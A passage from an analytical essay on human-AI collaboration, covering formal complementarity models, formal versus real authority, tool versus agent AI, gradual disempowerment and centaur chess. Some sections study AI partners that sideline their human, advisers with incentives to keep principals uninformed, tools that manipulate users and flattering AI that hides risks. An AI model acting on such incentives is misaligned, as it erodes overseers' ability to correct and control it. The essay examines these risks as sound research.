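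Amin and colleagues assume that the person treats the machine's answer as wholly independent evidence, a mistake known as correlation neglect. It is the mistake of the doctor who adjusts for a long flight that the program has already taken into account. The expected squared error of a person who uses the machine in this way is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The second term is the cost of overlap, and it produces two thresholds. The machine improves the person's decisions once τ_A exceeds the augmentation threshold,

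(τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

If the overlap is below one half, this is negative, so even a weak machine helps. The machine alone beats the person who uses it once τ_A exceeds the automation threshold,

[τ_H − 2λτ₀ + √((τ_H − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτ_H(τ₀ + τ_H))] / 4λ.

Proposition 6 of the paper gives the condition for complementarity. The pair can beat both the person alone and the machine alone only if

λ < 1/2 + τ_H / (2(τ₀ + τ_H)),

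and then only while the machine's precision lies between the two thresholds. When τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, the overlap must be below 0.75. At an overlap of 0.6, the thresholds are 0.4 and about 1.21, which gives these expected squared errors:

| Machine's precision | Person alone | Machine alone | Person using machine | Ideal combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
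| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

In the first row, the machine is so weak that the harm from double-counting outweighs the benefit of its advice. In the second, the pair does better than either side alone. In the third, the person should leave the decision to the machine. Less overlap extends the middle stage. At an overlap of 0.25, the pair stays ahead until the machine reaches the automation threshold of about 2.56 times the person's precision. At an overlap of 0.8, there is no middle stage, and the best choice switches directly from the person to the machine.

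Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually outperforms the person if machines keep improving and people don't get better at using them, but that it would never outperform a person who combined the evidence perfectly. Within this model, the person becomes a burden because they reason poorly about what information the machine already has, and better training or a better display could help. But the benefit might be small, since in the last row of the table, perfect reasoning lowers the machine's error only from 0.400 to 0.397.

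Both conclusions have limits. Even a perfect reasoner adds nothing if the machine has every cue the person has. But the machine may never become good enough to replace the person, because its precision stops rising once it has used every cue it can access. However much their cues overlap, leaving the decision to the machine alone is best only if the machine is more precise than the person, so a person who knows more than the machine can ever access remains useful.

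The overlap stays roughly constant as long as the machine draws cues at random from the same pool. A new sensor enlarges the pool and can change the overlap. For example, a camera can let the machine see the child's reaction to losing.

### Combining answers without a track record

A person could try to avoid these problems by following a simple rule, such as trusting whichever side is more confident. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that no such rule is safe in general, even when both sides are calibrated. When a calibrated side gives cases an 80 per cent probability of being positive, 80 per cent of them turn out positive.

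An invented example with 20 patients shows how a sensible rule can fail:

| Patients | Doctor's probability of illness | Program's probability of illness | Patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 80% | 8 |
| 2 | 80% | 30% | 0 |
| 2 | 30% | 80% | 0 |
| 8 | 30% | 30% | 3 |

The doctor and the program are both calibrated. If either decides alone, diagnosing illness whenever the probability it gives is above one half, it diagnoses 15 patients correctly. If the pair follows whichever is more confident, it wrongly diagnoses illness in all four disputed cases and gets only 13 patients right. Averaging the two probabilities gives 55 per cent in those cases, which leads to the same mistakes. But anyone who knew from past cases that patients are healthy whenever the two disagree would diagnose 17 correctly.

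Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it never does worse, in any possible setting, than the less accurate side. They prove that every reliable rule must in effect always follow the same side, except when the other side is completely certain. Being 95 per cent sure isn't enough, because when one side is 95 per cent sure and the other disagrees, the first may usually be wrong. This leaves a narrow role for a weaker partner, who could let the machine decide and step in only when an error is beyond doubt.

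The theorem covers yes-or-no questions in which every mistake is equally bad. It also requires a fixed rule that uses only the two probabilities, with no record of how they relate to each other and to the truth. Peng and colleagues say a combination can avoid the theorem's limit if the two sides' predictions are independent, or if someone can learn from past cases when to trust each side. Always following the person also counts as reliable, even if the person is less accurate than the machine, so the theorem doesn't favour machines.

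This theorem is also a worst-case result. In Yudkowsky's story, Humman cites an older no-free-lunch theorem as proof that no chess player is really better than another. Tessa replies that such theorems treat all logical possibilities equally, while in the real world some are far more likely than others. The same caution applies here, because this theorem shows that averaging can fail badly but not how often it does.

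### When overriding pays

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) drop the fixed rule and let the final decision depend on anything about the case. They assume a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. In the simplest version, whenever the person and the machine agree, their shared answer is the final decision.

The pair differs from the machine only where the person overrides it. If the person overrides the machine in 40 of 1,000 cases, correcting 25 errors and spoiling 15 right answers, the pair gets 10 more cases right than the machine alone. The pair beats the machine exactly when more than half of the overrides are right, a condition that Campagner and colleagues call Human Correction. To beat the person as well, the pair must usually be right when the person and the machine disagree and the pair goes with the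 machine. If the machine is more accurate than the person, Human Correction is enough, because a pair that beats the machine also beats the person.

A weaker partner can be wrong far more often than the machine and still help, as long as their few overrides are mostly right. This test is much easier to pass than efficiency seems to imply. Campagner and colleagues applied it to seven sets of medical data in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three of the seven, the final decisions were more accurate than either the doctors' first diagnoses or the AI's answers. In those three, the doctors' first diagnoses were slightly more accurate than the AI's answers. In the other four, the AI was more accurate, and the doctors would have done better by always following it.

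Campagner and colleagues attribute those four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine leads people to correct it less. Their own counts suggest instead that doctors overruled the AI often, but usually in the wrong cases. Doctors reading knee scans initially disagreed with the AI 507 times. They kept their own answer 440 times and were right in 202 of those cases, or 46 per cent. In the other three failures, doctors kept their own answer in 68 to 74 per cent of disagreements and were right 39 to 49 per cent of the time. All four studies used simulated AI systems, so doctors might behave differently with a tool they know well.

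### When the machine has a different target

All three formal treatments assume everyone agrees on what counts as a good answer. Peng and colleagues count correct classifications, Amin and colleagues give the person and the machine the same loss function, and Campagner and colleagues assume a correct answer against which to check each decision. But when the parent chose between two chess moves, neither was correct until somebody decided how much the child's interest mattered.

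The best weighting can change substantially when the machine's objective differs from the person's. In the earlier example, the machine's error variance is 1 and the person's is 9. If their skill stays the same but the machine's target is 3 units away from what the person wants, the machine's average squared error, measured against what the person wants, is 1 + 3² = 10, which is worse than the person's 9. The best weight for the person rises from 0.1 to about 0.53, and giving the person any weight improves on the machine alone.

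If the person can say how far off the target is, they can correct the machine's estimate by 3 units and go back to a weight of 0.1. In this case, their knowledge that the machine has the wrong target is much more valuable than their own estimate of the quantity.

Arbital's definition allows the same problem, because it measures a machine's choices by the machine's own preferences. A machine could be efficient relative to every person in every domain and still pursue something nobody wanted. People would be right to object to the outcome even if none of them could think of a better way to achieve the machine's goal. Their objection would change the outcome only if they could still change that goal.

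## The case that control of the goal becomes nominal

Some critics of the "bigger game" argument expect a person's control over a capable machine to become nominal, even if the person keeps the final say and the machine never disobeys.

### A queen with nowhere to go

A 2024 thought experiment called the Queen's Dilemma shows how this could happen in chess. An AI plays White. A person and a second AI play Black together, but the person may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six. The AI partner makes all of Black's other moves and may move any piece, including the queen. The die represents the difference in speed, since a machine can act many times for each decision a person makes.

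The person wants to win and tells the partner to put winning above everything else. If the person plays much worse than the partner, every six endangers Black's position. The partner can reduce the danger by placing its other pieces so that the queen has few moves, all of them unimportant. The person still has the right to choose any legal queen move, but the choice hardly affects the game.

Some invented numbers show when this would pay. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the person play every sixth turn instead of rolling a die, which gives them 6 turns in a game of 36. With the queen free, Black wins 90 per cent of games in which the person avoids a serious mistake, and loses every game in which they make one. Shutting the queen in makes the person harmless but lowers Black's chance of winning to 60 per cent. If the person errs on 5 per cent of their turns, a free queen gives Black a chance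 of

0.9 × 0.95⁶ = 0.66,

so the partner leaves the queen free. Now suppose the partner improves, so that the 90 per cent becomes 95 and the 60 becomes 75. A free queen gives Black 0.70, which is worse than 0.75, so the partner shuts the queen in. The person plays exactly as well as before, and has lost their influence because the machine got better.

One reply is that the person wants to take part in the game and not only win it, so the instruction left out part of the goal. A partner that understood the whole goal would weigh this preference separately from winning, as it would for the parent who wanted to make the choice personally. In the second case, it would leave the queen free if playing a real part mattered more to the person than the roughly 5 percentage points Black loses when the queen is free.

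This reply supports only part of the "bigger game" argument. It shows that a machine with the right goal needn't push people aside, but the person then has as much control as the machine calculates that they want. The reply also treats control purely as something people enjoy, when people also want it in case they have described the goal badly, as this player did. A player who realises halfway through that they wanted to take part needs a way to tell the partner, and some assurance that the partner will respond. A machine pursuing the original instruction might have a reason to ignore them. The off-switch game is a formal model of this problem, in which a machine may or may not let a person turn it off.

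The person does have some bargaining power, because they could threaten to play badly on purpose unless the partner gives them more to do. The partner would then have to give the person more control or take all of it away, and taking it away means playing without Black's strongest piece. In the example, the loss from playing without that piece falls from 30 percentage points to 20 as the partner improves, so the threat gets weaker.

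### Moves that only work together

A person can also lose control by accepting good advice. The parent would do this by playing a move that works only if the engine also picks every later move. *The Divine Move Paradox & Thinking as a Species* describes a player who may ask an engine for only one move per game. The player asks at the critical moment, plays the engine's move without understanding it, doesn't know how to continue, and loses.

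Suppose these are the player's chances of winning:

| Move | Engine plays the rest | Person plays the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The engine's first choice | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| A move the person understands | 0.70 | 0.50 |

A player who can ask the engine only once should ignore its first choice, but one who can ask on every turn should accept it and then has to keep asking. Before the move, going back to their own judgment would have lowered this second player's chance of winning from 0.95 to 0.50. After the move, doing so lowers their chance to 0.20. They have the same right to override the engine as before, but using it now hurts their chance of winning much more.

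The engine could instead recommend a move that suits the player's ability. In this example, doing so would keep the player in charge but reduce their chance of winning by 45 percentage points. In a harder position, the player might not understand any winning move. The essay then replaces the game with a battle or a relative's terminal illness, and asks whether anyone would want the commander or doctor to refuse the best decision because they couldn't understand it.

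The author also points out that people may learn the wrong lesson from trying such moves. A player who follows the engine once and loses could conclude that the move was bad, when they lost because they stopped following the engine. In the table, accepting the engine's first choice and then taking over is worse than either always following the engine or never following it. This is awkward for the "bigger game" argument, in which people take what they want from a machine's advice and ignore the rest.

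How often this happens depends on how easily a person can recover. A driver who stops following a navigation app can usually find another road. But a company that lets an AI agent reorganise its accounts may find that none of its staff can maintain the new system, even though each change was an improvement at the time.

### Formal and real authority

Economists studied a similar problem long before AI agents. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

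Their model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and a subordinate, called the adviser here. They choose one project or none. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her, and the adviser's favourite is worth aB to her on average. The number a, which lies between 0 and 1, is their congruence and measures how well the adviser's choices serve her.

By making an effort, the principal learns which project is best for her with probability E. The adviser is informed with probability e. If the principal is informed, she chooses her own favourite. If only the adviser is informed, she approves the adviser's proposal, because some projects are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Her expected payoff is

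EB + (1 − E)eaB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of her effort.

Let B be 1 and the cost be E²/2. A little more effort then brings a benefit of 1 − ae per unit and a cost of E per unit, so she does best by choosing

E = 1 − ae.

This version is simpler than Aghion and Tirole's. They assume that the cost rises too steeply for her ever to be certain, and they let the adviser's effort depend on hers, while here e is fixed. With congruence at 0.9, the results are:

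| Adviser's chance of being informed | Principal decides | Adviser in effect decides | Nobody decides | Expected benefit | Benefit after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.905 |

With the better adviser, the principal is about 50 per cent better off after accounting for her effort, but she makes less than a fifth as many decisions. Nobody has deceived her or taken away any of her rights. If congruence also rose to 1, she would make no effort and approve everything.

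A defender of the "bigger game" argument could welcome this, because the principal delegates the details and gets more of what she wants. That is fair if congruence really is 0.9, but the model assumes she knows it is.

Suppose the adviser is always informed and the principal believes congruence is 0.9 when it is 0.5. She still chooses E = 0.10, and gets 0.545 after effort instead of the 0.905 she expected. If she had known, she would have chosen E = 0.50 and got 0.625. So her mistake costs her 0.08, and the rest of the disappointment comes from having a less congruent adviser than she thought. In general, the mistake costs

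e²(believed congruence − true congruence)² / 2.

The same misjudgment therefore does four times as much harm with an adviser who is always informed as with one who is informed half the time.

A loss of 0.08 is fairly small, but the model assumes that even the adviser's favourite project has some value to the principal. Aghion and Tirole mention that an adviser with formal authority might sometimes impose very bad decisions, which would make congruence very negative. If congruence were −1 while the principal still believed it was 0.9, she would lose about 0.80 by approving whatever she hadn't investigated. She would have done better to reject every proposal and rely on her own research, for a payoff of 0.50.

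She might discover the mistake. In the simplest version of the model, congruence is the probability that she and the adviser prefer the same project. At E = 0.10, she learns enough to judge about 10 proposals in 100. If congruence is 0.5, she will disagree with about 5 of them instead of the 1 she expected, and should soon become suspicious. Her checks are less useful if the adviser serves her well on ordinary decisions and badly on rare, important ones. If one proposal in 1,000 is disastrous, she has only a 10 per cent chance of catching it.

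Formal authority gives a principal who knows nothing about the projects some real power, but only if the adviser can show her evidence that she can verify. As Aghion and Tirole note, she can then refuse to approve anything until the adviser rules out the harmful project.

### Too many decisions and too little time

A principal supervising several advisers has to divide her attention. If she has m identical advisers and the cost depends on her total effort, her best choice for each is

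E = (1 − ae) / m.

With ten advisers who are always informed and have a congruence of 0.9, she examines 1 per cent of each adviser's decisions. A person in charge of ten capable AI agents would have the same problem, and could easily be in charge of more.

Aghion and Tirole see an advantage in overloading managers, because subordinates work harder on their proposals when they expect fewer to be overruled. They conclude that the best-run organisations always overload their managers to some extent. This advantage might not carry over to AI, since a program doesn't need encouragement to analyse the next proposal.

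Deadlines have a similar effect. In another version of the model, the principal's only cost is delay. If she waits, she loses what the adviser's project would have earned in the meantime, but she may find a better one. Let h be her chance of success per day and T the number of days before the project becomes obsolete. Ignoring interest, she should approve it immediately if

a / (1 − a) ≥ hT.

Suppose she has a 10 per cent chance per day of finding the better project. If congruence is 0.5, she should investigate any project that will last more than about 10 days. If it is 0.9, she should approve any project shorter than about 90 days without looking. She should therefore check less when the adviser is more trustworthy or the projects are shorter.

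An adviser may also have a reason to keep the principal uninformed. Suppose the adviser gains b from its own favourite project and, on average, a fraction c of that from the principal's. Each increase in the principal's chance of being informed then changes the adviser's expected gain in proportion to

(c − e)b.

When c is 0.9, an adviser who is informed 60 per cent of the time benefits from helping the principal learn more, but one who is informed 95 per cent of the time does better if the principal learns less, even though their interests match closely. The AI partner that shuts in the queen has a similar incentive. The incentive disappears if c is 1, so a machine has it only if its goals still differ from what its owner wants, though a small difference is enough if the machine is capable.

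### Tools and agents

One way to preserve people's authority would be to build machines that only give advice. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which researched the dangers of AI. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. A tool calculates which action would do best on some measure, then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences and other promising actions. An agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action.

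*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces a passage in which Karnofsky called Google Maps, his example of a tool, far more intelligent than he was at planning routes. LessWrong's *Tool AI* points out that it doesn't drive the car. The difference between planning and acting matters more when the request is dangerous. If someone asked an AI to prevent human suffering, its options might include killing everyone and curing all diseases. A person reading a tool's report could reject the first option, while an agent might carry it out.

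Karnofsky also thought that tools should be the "default picture" of how artificial general intelligence would work. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* summarises the replies. Yudkowsky argued that such a tool would be difficult to build, and that it wasn't obvious developers should or would build general AI that way. The essayist Gwern argued that AIs restricted to computing answers for people would be less intelligent and less efficient, and questioned whether they would be safe. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he warns that a system which only answers questions might manipulate its users into asking easy ones, or change the world to make it easier to predict.

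Developers have since built both tools and agents. By Karnofsky's definitions, a chatbot that recommends a flight is a tool, and one that also books it is an agent. The definitions differ only in that last step, so a developer can often turn a tool into an agent by giving it access to a booking system. Yudkowsky and Gwern were right to doubt that AI would continue only to advise, however much users let agents do.

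A tool leaves formal authority with the user, who has to carry out each action, but it doesn't guarantee real authority. A driver who follows every instruction from Google Maps still steers but no longer chooses the route. Karnofsky's tool could help with this because it explains the alternatives. In the economists' model, a summary that halved the principal's cost of effort would double the share of decisions she made herself, from 10 to 20 per cent when the adviser is always informed.

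### Competition as a reason to remove people

The principal in the model is free to choose how closely to supervise, but in practice competition might force her to stop. Competitive pressure is central to "gradual disempowerment", Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 account of how people could lose influence over society as AI replaces them in one role after another, without any machine seizing power. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises how they expect this to happen. In the economy, people lose their jobs and then their part in economic decisions. In culture, AI produces more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, the state becomes an effective bureaucracy with no working means of democratic participation.

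The argument is that institutions have practical reasons to serve people. Governments need taxpayers and companies need workers, so both benefit from keeping people reasonably healthy, educated and content. If AI can do the work, those reasons weaken, and leaders who still involve people in decisions may fall behind rivals who don't. People would lose bargaining power, just as the player with the queen does as the partner learns to manage without it.

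Defenders of this view illustrate the competitive pressure with two rival teams of people and AI systems. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction but requires that its people stay in charge. Defenders predict that the first team will win and that its people will no longer be in charge of it.

Critics make the "bigger game" argument again, replying that the second team's AI can make all the same moves and leave its people to decide only what to do with the winnings. The argument works if keeping people in charge sets the team back only once. If the second team spends 10 per cent of its resources on making its AI trustworthy and then grows as fast as the first, it will always be nine tenths of its rival's size. But if human review makes it grow 1 per cent less each week, it will be 59 per cent of its rival's size after a year and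 7 per cent after five years.

Competition can also favour control, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, because errors are expensive. Both pressures could operate in the same firm, which would keep the checks that save it money and drop those that only give people a say in its decisions. A bank might keep checking large transfers for fraud but end the meetings where staff discuss what kinds of business to finance.

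### Who would still have power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of this but disputes that everyone would lose power. Human wages might disappear, but people would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them. People would also still be the main customers for culture, even if AI produced nearly all of it. The few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. If the answer was yes, they would be few enough to coordinate.

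The essay's author therefore expects the danger to come mainly from AI with the wrong goals, or from a small group of people gaining extreme power. The author guesses that those outcomes are about ten times as likely as one in which developers solve the technical problem of giving AI the right goals but everybody loses power anyway.

The argument about capital is weaker than it seems, because ownership is a kind of formal authority. Aghion and Tirole use shareholders as an example of people whose formal authority exceeds their real control. If AI manages the investments, runs the companies and advises the courts that enforce property rights, an owner could receive a large income and still have little say in how any of it works. The income would also depend on those institutions continuing to honour the owner's claim. Even if they did, people who own no capital would rely on the generosity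 of people who do. Some people would still set the objective, so a version of the strong claim would survive, but it would offer little to anyone else.

The author also asks why handing decisions to AI should count as a loss, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and AI with the right goals could serve them better than they serve themselves. The author compares human decision-making in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. The principal with the better adviser was in this position, and she gained by deciding less. But the less she checked, the less likely she was to catch the rare proposal that would do her serious harm.

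Another objection is that a gradual problem gives people time to study it and get help from AI. The essay adds that AI systems with slightly wrong goals might not keep them for long, since millions of these systems could work on fixing them. But its author also describes a scenario in which people don't want the help. They prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks, and companies supply it. A minority insists on truthful systems, but uses AI less and controls a shrinking share of the wealth. The author found this scenario more convincing than expected. It weakens the earlier reply that people can ask their advisers for the truth, because people in the scenario have reasons to avoid hearing the truth.

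Jedlička doubts that a society would drift this far without serious conflict. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that reinforces the trend, whereas people can also resist, organise and change course. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. People also act on what they expect. If enough customers wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail, their withdrawals can make it fail. Similarly, the belief that AI is about to replace people could cause upheaval before AI can replace them. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

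This is a good reason to distrust any forecast of a smooth decline. But Jedlička offers his historical comparisons as illustrations of patterns that might recur, and they don't establish that resistance would succeed. Resistance also needs leverage. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and tax revolts because governments need the money. People have most of this leverage while machines still depend on them, which is also when the loss of control is hardest to see. That counts against waiting to deal with each problem as it appears.

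## What people have added to chess engines

Testing can partly answer whether a weaker partner can improve a stronger machine's results, and chess players have been doing this since 1998. At first, a top grandmaster could still beat the engines, but players continued the tests long after no human could beat them.

### Advanced and freestyle chess

A year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults an engine but chooses the moves. He expected the engine to prevent blunders while the person supplied the strategy. He played the first match in June 1998, against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had an hour per game and could consult the engine Fritz 5, and in two of the six games they could also search a database of past games. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, so the engines seem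 to have helped the weaker player more, probably by catching mistakes that Kasparov would otherwise have exploited. Fritz didn't compete on its own, so the match couldn't show whether either player working with Fritz was better than Fritz alone.

Freestyle chess allows any mixture of human and computer help, including teams of a person and an engine, which players call centaurs. In June 2005 an online freestyle tournament attracted grandmasters and amateurs using engines, as well as Hydra, a purpose-built machine in Abu Dhabi that evaluated about 150 million positions a second. Hydra entered twice, scoring 3½ out of 8 without human help and 4 out of 8 with it. Neither entry reached the quarter-finals, partly because Hydra's operators made mistakes. In the same month, Hydra beat Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, by 5½ to ½.

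A team of two American amateurs won the tournament. They ran three ordinary computers at once, compared the engines' suggestions and chose which lines the engines should search more deeply. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good process could beat strong players with a worse one.

Seven more tournaments in the series followed by 2008. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that centaurs consistently came first, although engines were already stronger than any person. One of those winners was Hydra's own team, which finished a full point ahead in April 2006 with the machine at full power, so hardware mattered too. In a 2017 freestyle event with $20,000 in prizes, however, an engine playing alone came first and the best centaur came third. One tournament is weak evidence, but Amin and colleagues' model predicts this kind of shift once a machine passes the automation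 threshold.

Shoresh and Loewenstein also cite a study that compared the same players' results in ordinary and freestyle tournaments and found no relationship between the two. The study's researchers inferred that centaurs need different skills, perhaps in configuring engines and analysing data. Alternatively, the engines may have made up for most differences in chess skill, leaving the results to depend on hardware and luck.

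### Nickel against Hydra

Arno Nickel, a German grandmaster of correspondence chess, played Hydra at a slower pace. He beat an older version in both games of a six-month match, then drew a five-month game against the version that had beaten Adams.

One of Hydra's designers put its strength above 3000 Elo, while Nickel's rating in ordinary play never passed 2128. He should have scored less than 1 per cent by the Elo formula. But he earned that rating playing alone against the clock, and in these games he had other programs and months to use them. The result is good evidence that a person with several engines and plenty of time could beat a stronger engine in 2005, but we can't tell from it how much of the advantage came from Nickel.

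### Correspondence chess today

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) still allows engines in its world championship. Players have several days per move, and finals last two or three years. The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) has counted the results of the first 32 finals, and *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) gives the official result of the 33rd.

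| Final | Years | Games counted | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 85 | 22 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 120 | 52 | 43% |
| 20th | 2004–11 | 105 | 71 | 68% |
| 25th | 2009–13 | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 136 | 127 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 119 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 136 | 126 | 93% |

A poster in *Chess AI*, a thread on the chess site Lichess, claims that every game in the championship now ends in a draw unless somebody transmits the wrong move. Another adds "or when one of the players dies". That was true of the 33rd final, where all ten wins followed from the sudden death of a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, and the ten players who gained them shared the title. Tani wrote in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (August 2026) that 54 per cent of the games in the 34th final had finished, all in draws. That final has 15 players because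 the organisers couldn't find 17 who were qualified and willing.

The final of the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship had 17 decisive games, but one player lost 13 of them, according to *32nd iccf wc statistics*, a thread on Chess.com. In another thread, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a poster ran a couple of those losses through Stockfish and found the final positions even, so something other than the moves may have decided those games. Without that player's games, 116 of 120 ended in draws. Four players tied for first place, and Jon Edwards of the United States won on a tie-break of 68.25 to 68. He had won two games, one because of a clerical error, as he explains in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023).

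Edwards nevertheless thinks that people matter. His magazine article *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) describes his 2017 win over Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. Edwards's twelfth move appeared to lose a knight, and engines rejected it for days. But when he started an engine from the position four moves later, where White sacrifices a bishop to expose Black's king, it evaluated the position as winning for White. Edwards knew this sacrifice well and had written a book about it. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, reached the same position soon afterwards and played a different move.

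An engine can't search every continuation equally deeply, so it spends little time on moves that look bad early in the search. Edwards improved the result by choosing where the engine searched, and the engine then checked his idea. The amateurs who won in 2005 worked much the same way.

This advantage may have been temporary. Edwards says that his best ideas were beyond the engines of the time, and that neural-network engines have since changed everything. His main remaining hope is slow manoeuvring behind fixed pawns. He tried this against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final, with a four-step plan to lure one of Black's pawns forward. The plan stalled because its next step would have taken so long that Osipov could have claimed a draw under the fifty-move rule. A commenter in *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American* says that people once spent dozens of hours working with engines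 to prove that a position was winning, and that Stockfish 15 quickly refutes their analysis.

Players may succeed because of better hardware rather than their own contribution. Edwards attributes Russian players' poor result in a recent team Olympiad to sanctions that cut them off from powerful computers. But three of the ten players who shared the 33rd world title were Russian, so the disadvantage can't have been decisive in that championship.

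### What draws can show

A high share of draws doesn't prove that the people contribute nothing. Draws become more common as players make fewer mistakes, whether a person or an engine prevents them. For example, a person can save a draw by overriding an engine's losing plan. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) quotes Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, as writing that experts already agreed that proper play by both sides should end in a draw. Three quarters of the games in his 1886 title match were decisive, compared with less than a quarter of the slow games in Carlsen's five title matches.

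Some invented numbers show how draws can hide a person's contribution. Suppose an engine alone would lose one game in 50 at this level, and a good human partner cuts that to one in 200. Over the 16 games of a final, the engine alone would have a 72 per cent chance of losing no games, and the pair would have a 92 per cent chance. Both would usually finish unbeaten, even though the person prevents three quarters of the losses.

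The draws do show that players at this level hardly ever outplay one another when everyone has a good engine. To measure what the players add, organisers would have to enter some who always play their engine's first choice, with the same hardware and time as everyone else. Edwards calls it a fantasy that someone running Stockfish on a laptop could draw with the best correspondence players, and he challenges sceptics to prove otherwise. The championship results don't settle this, because nobody knows which finalists, if any, already always play their engine's first choice.

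The ICCF is looking for ways to make the results more informative. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) announces a trial of a scoring system that treats some draws as better than others. In *ICCF tries to value draws*, another forum member replies to Uski by describing an event in which players must start from set openings, as engines do in their own tournaments. Openings that favour one side would give a skilled human partner more chances to turn a draw into a win or a loss into a draw.

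### A manager for two players

Since tournaments can't isolate the person's contribution, Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated the person with Maia, a neural network trained to imitate human moves, at a rating of about 1900. They paired it with a network from Leela, an engine that learned chess only by playing against itself. Neither network searched ahead. The team played any move both networks suggested, and when they disagreed, a third program, called the manager, chose between their suggestions.

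In the first experiment the two partners were about equally strong. Each team played 1,000 games against a weakened version of Stockfish, with these results:

| Who plays or chooses | Score per game | Elo gain over Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 | −36 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 | 0 |
| Stockfish as manager, shallow search | 0.478 | 55 |
| Stockfish as manager, best result | 0.501 | 71 |
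| Trained manager | 0.544 | 101 |
| "Oracle" manager | 0.799 | 311 |

The Elo gains come from applying the rating formula to the scores. A manager that chose at random scored between the two partners, so mixing styles didn't help without a way to tell which partner to trust.

The trained manager started with no knowledge of chess. Whenever the partners disagreed in a practice game, the program tried each suggestion, played the game to the end and recorded the result. The manager learned from these results which partner's suggestion to choose in which positions. Its input included the position but not the suggested moves, so it could not learn to pick good moves itself.

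Stockfish was a far better player, and at its deepest setting it would have scored 0.942 against the same opponent choosing its own moves, but it did worse as a manager than the trained one. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the "curse of knowledge". Stockfish evaluates a move by how well the game would go if Stockfish played the rest, but Maia and Leela have to finish the game and may not find the follow-up. Knowing what the players can handle is therefore more important for a manager than playing well. The person who could ask an engine for only one move lost for the same reason.

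Some knowledge of the game seems to help. The trained manager learned to attend more to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to others, although nobody had taught it how the pieces move. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for a simple rule behind its choices, such as picking Maia in blocked positions, but found only small effects, so a person would have trouble learning its method by studying it.

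The gain shrank as the partners became less equal. The experimenters kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with three successively stronger networks. With the first, both the trained manager and Stockfish still beat Leela alone, and Stockfish was now the better manager. With the other two, neither manager beat Leela alone. The oracle still made large gains by following Maia in the few positions where it mattered a great deal, which are the positions a supervisor would need to recognise.

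The oracle's results probably exaggerate what a human partner could offer, because it made each decision by trying both moves against an exact copy of the opponent and choosing the one that turned out better. Almost any second opinion would look useful under those conditions. If two moves each had an independent 50 per cent chance of winning, someone who could try both first would win 75 per cent of the time, even if the second suggestion reflected no special insight. The experiment also used no real people, and human centaurs can do more than choose between two moves. Edwards, for instance, had his engine examine a third.

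### Positions that engines misjudge

A person should overrule an engine in some easily described positions, such as fortresses, where the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side can't break, however many extra pieces it has. The blocked position that Stockfish scores as winning for White is a fortress, and Leela does no better on it. In a reply to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a reader explains that Stockfish's developers accept a change only after testing it in a long series of games between versions, and that detecting fortresses hasn't added enough strength to justify the extra code. The reader thinks a slightly weaker version without the fault would be easy to make.

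Fortresses also occur in serious play. In one of Edwards's correspondence games, a respected opening book gave only one continuation, and the engines of the time also favoured it because it left White a pawn ahead. But Black could draw the resulting endgame by blocking the dark squares. Edwards saw this, chose a rook move that led to a different endgame, and won. The engines had made the same kind of error that the blocked position illustrates, although a current engine might not make it in that game.

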